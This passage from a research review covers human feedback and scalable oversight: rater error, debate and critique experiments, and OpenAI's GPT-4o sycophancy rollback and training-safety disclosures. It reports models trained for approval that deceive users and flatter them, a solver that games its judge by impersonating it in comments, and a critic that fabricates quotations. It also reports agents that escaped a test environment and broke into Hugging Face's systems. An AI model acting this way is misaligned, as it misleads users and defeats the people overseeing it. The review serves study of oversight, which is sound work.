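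The original experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often ordinary preference training makes a model misleading, but it shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information to tell which answers are correct. In a reading test, a developer can fix this by supplying the passage. In science, the missing information may not exist yet, as with a compound that nobody has tested, or it may be in raw data that the rater never sees.

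A second experiment supports this reading. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied small Llama models that advised customers in a simulated shop, before and after training for user satisfaction. They controlled what the models knew about a feature the customer wanted. After training, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the product information did not mention it, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the information showed that the product lacked it.

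Liang and colleagues estimated each model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They found that the models' claims no longer matched those beliefs, although the models had not become more confused about the facts. A model that did this as a research assistant might report that a compound is stable because the scientist hopes it is, even though nobody has measured its stability.

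People may also struggle to recognize misleading answers. Liang and colleagues asked 1,500 participants in two studies to look for empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with true statements). Agreement between participants was close to chance, at 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Raters would therefore probably not apply a rubric criterion such as "does not mislead" consistently.

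### Small models and short deadlines

The models in these experiments were small and are now old. Larger models make fewer mistakes but also argue better, so it is hard to predict how often their mistakes would get past a rater. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared language models with people as persuaders. Participants agreed with the models in 83% of trials and with the people in 65%. After the conversations, participants' average confidence was at least 78%, but their accuracy was never above 69%.

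In the final trials, participants agreed 90% of the time with models that had been helpful earlier, compared with 55% for models with a mixed record. For human persuaders, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This could matter in long annotation projects, where a rater who has approved a hundred sound plans may check the next one less carefully.

In the same experiment, people may have resisted false claims better when a person made them. Human persuaders did significantly better with true claims than with false ones, but for models the difference fell just short of significance. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that people treat the sources differently.

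Critics fairly object to the three-minute limit in Wen and colleagues' reading task. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes an ordinary reader about 15 minutes, so the raters could only skim it. But commercial annotators often work at this pace, including those who labelled comparisons for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Neither Wen's team nor the critics varied the time limit, so nobody knows how quickly the false positive rate would fall if raters had longer.

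Asking a model to explain itself may not protect a hurried rater from accepting wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned a bonus for each correct verdict on a model's answers. They accepted more answers as correct when they could read the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. In an example with 1,000 answers, the study's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 43% to 55%.

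### Choice blindness

Raters can also be wrong about their own choices. In a 2005 psychology experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and many then explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with preference comparisons. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and gave written reasons for ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the page displayed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with Venus.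 When the page displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

People probably noticed more often than the 9% figure, because someone who suspected a fault in the website but said nothing counted as not noticing. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. The answers were also short, unfamiliar and often similar in quality, so participants had little reason to remember their choice. A biochemist who had chosen a plan because it included a fluorescence check would be more likely to notice that the check had disappeared.

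The result should worry developers who ask raters to justify their choices as a quality check, because a sensible written reason is weak evidence that the rater had that reason when choosing. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since real annotation websites do not swap people's choices.

In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 160,000 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and trained two small reward models on the altered data. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed at random, and was still above 61% with 30% reversed. The average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved with 16% of the labels reversed for the smaller model and with 33% reversed for the larger one.

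This is roughly what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for random errors. Errors on close calls did more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the reward models learned almost nothing useful, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact. Raters are probably also least sure of their choices on close calls.

Wu then used the faulty reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half of the labels reversed, the labels contained no information about which answer was better, so the chosen answers were no better than random ones. But the faulty model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

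Wu told 13 model judges that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider. The typical judge reversed its choice 91% of the time.

### Agreement, confidence and length

The best-known early study of models agreeing with users is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. They found that five AI assistants often told users what they wanted to hear, and linked this to preference data that rewards answers matching the user's views. But as Wen and colleagues point out, when Sharma's group tested whether people could be fooled, they explicitly instructed the model to deceive.

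Newer evidence suggests that raters do prefer agreement, but unevenly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) analysed three public collections of people's comparisons of answers. HH-RLHF comes from crowd workers, Chatbot Arena from its website's users, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. A model judge rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In two checks, the judge matched human labels about 92% and 93% of the time.

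The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual claims with evidence on both sides | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Wrong claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

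Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because it involves users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters do not simply like flattery. They add that a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong. Two of the three groups still leaned towards agreement on claims with evidence on both sides, which are the closest to open scientific questions.

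This weak preference may affect training more than its size suggests. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 59% of the HH-RLHF pairs that differed in agreeableness, and the theorem on sycophancy described earlier shows how training can amplify a preference of that size. But raters compared whole answers, and the more agreeable ones may have been better in other ways. To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers would have to change only an answer's stance.

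The large differences between collections suggest that developers can reduce the problem through their choice of raters and instructions. Chatbot Arena users, who judge answers to their own questions, strongly preferred agreement even when their claims about morals or relationships were wrong. Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred correction. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is worst when people rate answers to their own requests, although the collections differ in many other ways.

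Wen and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which people approved of flawed answers because they were assertive (Hosking and colleagues) or wordy (Kabir and colleagues). They also cite Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model on votes from a question-and-answer website and got longer answers of lower quality. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed. Reward models apparently rely more on features that are easy to detect as labels become less informative.

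### Whether scientists would be fooled

Neither Wen's team nor Wu asked scientists to judge work in their own field, and the raters in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' collections were not selected for expertise. The closest to domain experts were Wen and colleagues' ten programmers, who understood the task and could run tests. Their false positive rate started lower than the readers' but still rose by 18 points, and nine of the ten made more errors after the model's training than before.

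The closest evidence that scientists favor answers they agree with comes from Bao and colleagues' survey, in which scientists preferred hypotheses similar to their own. This preference may reflect their knowledge as much as a liking for agreement.

Goel and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging. Their machine-learning experts had 45 minutes per judgement and noticed that the plans had become less feasible, which the automatic grader had missed. Time and expertise evidently protect against some kinds of padding. But nobody knows which of those plans would have worked, so the experiment can't show how often the experts accepted a bad one.

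A direct test would give biochemists enzyme plans written by a model before and after preference training. Some plans would contain a known flaw, such as a fluorescence check that could not detect the problem it was meant to catch. Half of the biochemists would have five minutes per plan and half would have 45. The experiment would measure how often the experts approve flawed plans (the false positive rate), and how much of the rise after training disappears when they have 45 minutes.

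## Experiments on helping people judge work they cannot check alone

A biochemist may approve a flawed plan, even with 45 minutes to review it, if she has never run the kind of test it describes. Researchers have therefore tried giving raters help other than extra time. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people supervise models whose work they could not reliably judge alone.

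For the enzyme plan, a second model could point out that the fluorescence check would not detect a compound that dims the signal. This assumes that the biochemist can recognize a flaw when shown it more easily than she can find it herself. Two models could also debate the plan, one defending it and the other attacking it, while she decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A developer could also divide a question among specialists, each of whom says only whether the answer lies in her own field. This assumes that each specialist can reliably tell when the answer lies outside her field, even if she doesn't know what it is.

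In many of the experiments, a weaker language model stands in for the human judge. Evidence about people is thinner.

### Criticisms and false alarms

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues reported that model-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but their own answers were harder to criticize. In 2024, OpenAI tested a critic model on code written by language models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite both projects as evidence that critics help people find flaws, but warn that critics can report problems that do not exist.

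False alarms can outnumber real ones when most of the work is sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 enzyme plans have a serious flaw. A critic describes the flaw in 80 of them, but also reports an imaginary flaw in 15% of the 900 sound plans. The biochemist receives 215 warnings, and only 37% are genuine. Checking them at ten minutes each would take her about 36 hours. If she trusts every warning, training will penalize 135 sound plans. The critic misses the other 20 flawed plans, and she may read those less carefully than she would have without it.

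### Debates in front of human judges

Debate experiments in 2024 gave mixed results, probably because they gave judges different amounts of information. Khan and colleagues used questions about passages that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debates between stronger models made both human judges and weaker model judges more accurate. A study led by Kenton gave the judge the same information as the debaters, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. There, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly. Some of the gain in Khan's experiment may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful evidence. Debate could similarly help a rater who has no time to read the papers that a plan cites, but debaters would have no result to quote for a compound that nobody has tested.

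Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reported a larger test with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. The false statements fit a common false belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably think that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market.

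The researchers recruited 507 people online, about half of whom started with the correct general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Most then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. For comparison, one group took part in a "consultancy", in which a single copy of the model argued for one statement, whether or not it was true. After the debate, another group answered a related question instead of the original one.

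| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the rise in the first row is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and roughly half of it could have come from people dropping their first choice and guessing. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterwards, but about 46 would have been right if everyone had guessed. Pooling the three groups that answered the same question before and after a debate gives stronger evidence. Among these roughly 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is well above guessing.

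Even so, about four in ten of the judgements were wrong. A reward model can learn from labels this poor if the errors are random, but errors caused by a persuasive argument would not be random. Confidence helped identify the better judgements. In a pool of participants who had read debates, the 28% who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. Discussion with other people after the debate barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

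### Why the model judges gained less

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several other models barely changed.

The researchers suggest that the larger models had already learned most of the facts in training, so a debate could give them little new information. They also suspect that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters. Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5 in ability to benefit, and Gemma too weak to follow the arguments. But they presume the human judges were the furthest behind the debaters, and people did benefit, so the size of the gap can't fully explain the results.

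Some model judges were also told to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Debate pushed Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. This resembles confirmation bias, but the model may simply have been following the instruction.

Another risk is that a critic or opposing debater built from the model that wrote the plan will miss the same flaws that model missed, as can happen when a policy grades its own work. Carro and colleagues found some evidence that variety among judges helps. On panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models, discussion after a debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate. The varied panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing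 models.

The result with human judges is encouraging but does not carry over directly to research. The researchers wrote the statements, and no domain expert checked them. The judges were members of the public, and the questions concerned recorded facts, not whether a long chain of reasoning is sound.

### Debate as a source of training rewards

If debate makes a judge more accurate, a developer could use the judge's verdicts as rewards. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate improves accuracy, without training any model. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with known answers. A stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, the same setup without the critic.

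The judges' scores are macro-F1 values, which average how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the solution itself, based on a review of transcripts in which its verdict was correct.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from the critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
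|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the judges' false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it. However, the first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions.

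Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the other models had written. Neither condition was met in those pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

The assumption that checking is easier than solving also has only moderate support. Elasky and colleagues report that models that solved 60% to 74% of problems were 76% to 91% accurate when verifying solutions. But a verifier that accepted every solution would be right 60% to 74% of the time, so the advantage of checking over solving is smaller than these figures suggest.

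Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Leaving out the later exchanges changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairs. The successful method was therefore closer to critique than to debate. The critic had also not been trained to win, and most of its mistakes were failures to object rather than false alarms.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train a model on such verdicts. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.) At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, for example, the solver received a reward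 of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known answers to measure accuracy but not to set these rewards.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers. The gap widened later in training. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell while the reward kept rising. The solver trained without a critic had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all of its solutions contained them. This matters for open scientific questions, where a developer can't measure accuracy and so can't tell when to stop training.

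Training also made the critic worse. In early experiments it wrote ever longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which is enough to name a missing control but perhaps not to explain a subtle statistical error. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the solver lost. By the end of training it rarely conceded and often objected to trivial ambiguities in the question.

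When the judge could not reason before voting, the critic went further, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, so replies may help more during training with a weak judge than Elasky and colleagues' results suggest. A critic trained to win is rewarded for every false alarm that the judge accepts, whereas an untrained critic raises false alarms by mistake.

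The researchers also used known answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. This critic learned slowly, although a similar one quickly learned to classify solutions correctly. A helper can evidently have the right answer and still fail to persuade a stubborn judge. When the judge compared two solutions instead of marking one, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster, so preference comparisons do not protect against this kind of manipulation.

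In theory, a few wrong verdicts from a judge can cause many mistakes by a learner. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees only the judge's verdicts, never the right answers. They prove that for some problems, a learner that would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge makes on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs k times. When a learner sees the answers themselves, k wrong answers add only about k mistakes in the long run. These are worst cases, and nobody has measured how close real training comes to them.

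### Asking specialists what the answer is not

Some questions span several fields, so no single person can check the whole answer. Suppose the signal in an enzyme test drops after a scientist adds a compound. The compound may have inhibited the enzyme, dimmed the fluorescence or formed clumps that trap the enzyme, or the enzyme may have lost activity beforehand. A fluorescence specialist may be able to rule out dimming without knowing what caused the drop.

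*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy using specialists who each judge one answer option. For every question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether her option is correct. A yes identifies the right answer, and a no rules out one wrong option.

Suppose specialists have each ruled out one of the four options on 200 questions, and the model chose the ruled-out option on 20 of them. Those 20 answers are certainly wrong. But each question has three wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of them, so she catches only about a third of the model's wrong answers. The model therefore got about 60 questions wrong, and its accuracy is about 70%. With K options, and r the rate at which the model chose the ruled-out one,

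accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × r

For K = 4 and r = 10%, this gives 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%.

The formula assumes that the specialist is chosen at random. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and all its errors fall on one tempting wrong option. If the specialists could choose what to rule out, they might avoid that option and reject the two obvious ones. The model would then never choose a ruled-out option, and the formula would give an accuracy of 100%. Specialists' errors also distort the estimate. Even with random choice, if 5% of the options they rule out are correct, r rises to 13% and the estimate falls from 70% to 61%.

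Ruling out an option also provides less information than giving the answer. To be as precise as n right answers, a developer needs

n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy)

ruled-out options. That is about four times as many for four options and an accuracy of 70%, but 71 times as many for 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. The method is therefore least efficient for hard questions with many possible answers, which are the ones most likely to need several specialists.

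Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing collections of questions. On medical licensing questions, 300 ruled-out options gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7% for a small OpenAI model, matching its accuracy on the whole set. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't test whether real specialists would be as reliable.

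They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining calls to a language model. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on GPQA's science questions, mathematics and classifying medical abstracts. The search did not change the language model's parameters. The researchers reported results from the better of two scoring methods, which somewhat overstates the systems' performance. Before this approach could be used on an experimental plan, someone would have to turn the question of whether the plan is sound into a list of options.

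### How much review people have time for

All these methods still require human attention. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a reviewer who makes a series of small checks on a model's claim and rejects it as soon as one fails. More checks make her less likely to accept a false claim, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

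For example, suppose a reviewer accepts a claim only if it passes every check, and each check independently has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim and a 5% chance of wrongly failing a true one. With five checks, she accepts 3% of false claims and 77% of true ones. With ten, she accepts 0.1% of false claims but only 60% of true ones. If her total time is fixed, doing ten checks also leaves less time for each, so she may make more errors.

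Zhang and colleagues need to know in advance how likely each check is to expose a false claim. This is possible for a conference schedule, where the reviewer can pick one requirement at random and see whether the schedule meets it. It is much harder for an enzyme plan whose flaw is a missing control, because the reviewer can't sample something that nobody has listed. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues that divided an argument among judges so that each saw only one step. Judgements of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

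The amount of work to review is growing quickly. Pal and Mueller (2026) report in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* that an automated research system called FARS wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours in early 2026, or about one every two and a half hours. A specialist who took four hours to review each paper would need nearly 17 working weeks to review less than 18 days of output.

Pal and Mueller built a tool that maps such papers by topic, quality and recurring weaknesses, so that experts can decide which to read. It relies on scores and comments from an automated reviewer, which gave about three quarters of the first 103 papers a score between 5 and 6. Scores this close together do little to separate good papers from bad ones, and the tool will not show a flaw that the automated reviewer missed.

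In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of models' output could overwhelm reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They propose that independent auditors select important pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If those people can't, the work stops until they can. The proposal is for companies that build AI, but a laboratory that uses models to plan experiments could do the same without reviewing every plan.

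Bodkin and colleagues also state that there is "no documented case" of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. They make the claim in passing and cite no survey of developers' practices. It fits the evidence on debate described here, which all comes from research experiments. For critique, the claim is true only if "production" is defined narrowly, because Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek gave annotators a model's criticisms to guide them as they labelled proofs for training DeepSeekMath-V2. Developers also publish little about how they collect their labels, so some may use these methods without saying so.

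## What developers and paid experts report from practice

Developers usually say little about how they use human feedback, but OpenAI has published two accounts of one failure. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model used in its ChatGPT assistant, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

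### How the GPT-4o update reached users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes its models on good answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning that combines several rewards, based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April 2025 update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and gave the model fresher data.

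Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, the starting policy corrects it half the time, and the combined reward is 0.20 higher for correcting the user than for agreeing. The trained model then corrects the user about 88% of the time, according to the formula for the optimal policy with β at 0.1. Now suppose two changes would each lower the gap by 0.12. With either change alone, the model still corrects the user 69% of the time, but with both, the gap is −0.04 and the rate falls to 40%.

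OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The new model generally did well on the standard behaviour tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before launch, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none named sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

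The company launched an update with good numbers despite a few testers' unfavorable impressions, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both measured some of the same things, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial could show that users disliked a model, but not that they liked it for a bad reason.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

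In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might help a scientist, who can press thumbs-up within seconds but may need weeks to find out whether the advice worked. In the second account, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would treat hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Until then, it had measured hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

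### What one failure can establish about cause

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The company changed several things at once, and neither account describes training the model without the thumbs-up reward, which would be the obvious way to measure that reward's effect.

The system prompt, rather than training, may have caused the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain it. OpenAI said its emergency change to the prompt reduced much of the harm, so the instructions did affect the behaviour. But an instruction can also suppress a habit learned in training, so the fix does not show whether the flattery came from the prompt or from training.

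The case is better evidence about testing, because it shows that a model can pass a developer's tests and please its users while behaving in a way that the developer's written rules discourage. It is unclear how informative the testers' unease was, though it seems in hindsight to have been prescient, because OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease was weak evidence of a problem with this one.

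Nobody measured how the update affected scientific answers. The controlled experiments described earlier are stronger evidence that training on approval can cause sycophancy, while this case shows that an experienced developer can miss the problem.

### From crowd workers to specialists

ChatGPT's users rate answers for free, and few are experts on the questions they ask. For specialist subjects, developers and their suppliers increasingly pay people with professional training. InstructGPT's contractors mostly wrote and ranked answers to everyday requests. In more recent projects, physicians, chemists and mathematicians have created tasks, written rubrics and graded proofs.

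The experts' work has therefore changed from quickly choosing between two answers to something closer to setting and marking an exam. A developer can use one rubric to score thousands of answers, so a mistake in it does more damage than one careless choice between two answers.

Projects usually select specialists by their degrees, work experience or a short test. These show that a person knows chemistry, but not that she has run the assay in question. Second reviewers can also miss many errors, as the audits of exam questions showed.

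Pay varies widely. The Guardian reported in *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025) that starting pay at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, was $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for more qualified ones. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically earned $100 to $150. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, said in 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. This is the company's own claim, and an hourly average does not show how many hours of work people get.

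Raters have complained that they have too little time. One GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that her time limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and that in this time she had to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words. Raters under this pressure are likely to skim, and the experiments on persuasive answers suggest that hurried raters often approve wrong answers.

Raters may also have to judge subjects they do not know. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported, in *Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise*, that GlobalLogic raters could no longer skip prompts for lack of specialist knowledge. Under new guidelines, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. If developers keep these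 notes with the scores, they can distinguish a non-expert's guess about cardiology from a cardiologist's judgment, which they cannot do from the scores alone.

Secrecy makes these conditions hard to study. Josh Dzieza's *Inside the AI Factory* (2023), an investigation for The Verge and New York magazine, described workers who did not know which system they were training and whose contracts forbade them to discuss the work. Such rules protect trade secrets, but they also prevent specialists from asking colleagues about doubtful cases. Journalists hear mostly from people willing to break the rules, who may be unhappier than the rest, so interviews can show that these conditions exist but not how common they are among paid scientists.

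Some raters use a language model to do their work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked crowd workers to summarize the abstracts of medical papers and estimated that 33% to 46% used a language model. Goel and colleagues caught an annotator doing this in a pilot with machine-learning experts, but a single case can't establish how common it is among specialists. Specialists have more to lose if caught, but their tasks also take hours, so the shortcut is more tempting.

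Raters who copy the same chatbot do more harm than raters who are merely careless, because they also share its errors. Their agreement rate rises, even though the developer is getting one model's opinion instead of the two expert opinions it paid for.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about human review

In 2026 OpenAI published much more about how people supervise training, largely because its agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the new disclosures therefore concern dangerous behaviour and contain only indirect evidence of how anyone checks scientific answers.

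OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", conceding that present practice falls short of it.

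*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, people review training data by hand alongside AI agents that look for faulty tasks, and someone is on call to answer urgent alerts. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. According to a Chinese-language account by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee looks for holes in the finished document's argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the document, and any one of them can stop the run. When the post appeared, OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice.

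Giving each reviewer a veto is a strict rule, but the reviewers all read the same document, so they could all overlook a problem left out of both the safety case and the dissenting report.

One of the guidelines conflicts with step-by-step supervision, because a grader can't mark reasoning steps it can't see. OpenAI recommends that automatic graders not see a model's private reasoning, since a model that loses reward for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions. The advice follows training runs in which graders accidentally scored this reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence about those runs. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found that the accident had not made the models harder to monitor. Developers who want step labels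 for scientific work could still ask the model to set out its argument in the answer, where graders can see it.

The review also confirms that language models act as graders in some of OpenAI's training. Monitoring is partly automated too. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that automatic checks examine every frontier training run and pass suspicious behaviour on to people. In one case in September, a person began reviewing an alert within three minutes. Such quick responses do not help with problems that the checks fail to flag.

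Informal use by staff has again revealed problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before letting staff use the model again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before outside release.

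On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements giving four independent assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to training data and intermediate versions of models where their work requires it. Apollo will investigate, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

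The table separates what OpenAI has stated from what outsiders would need to know to judge its use of scientific expertise.

| Part of training | What OpenAI has stated | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | People and existing models write them | What share comes from domain experts |
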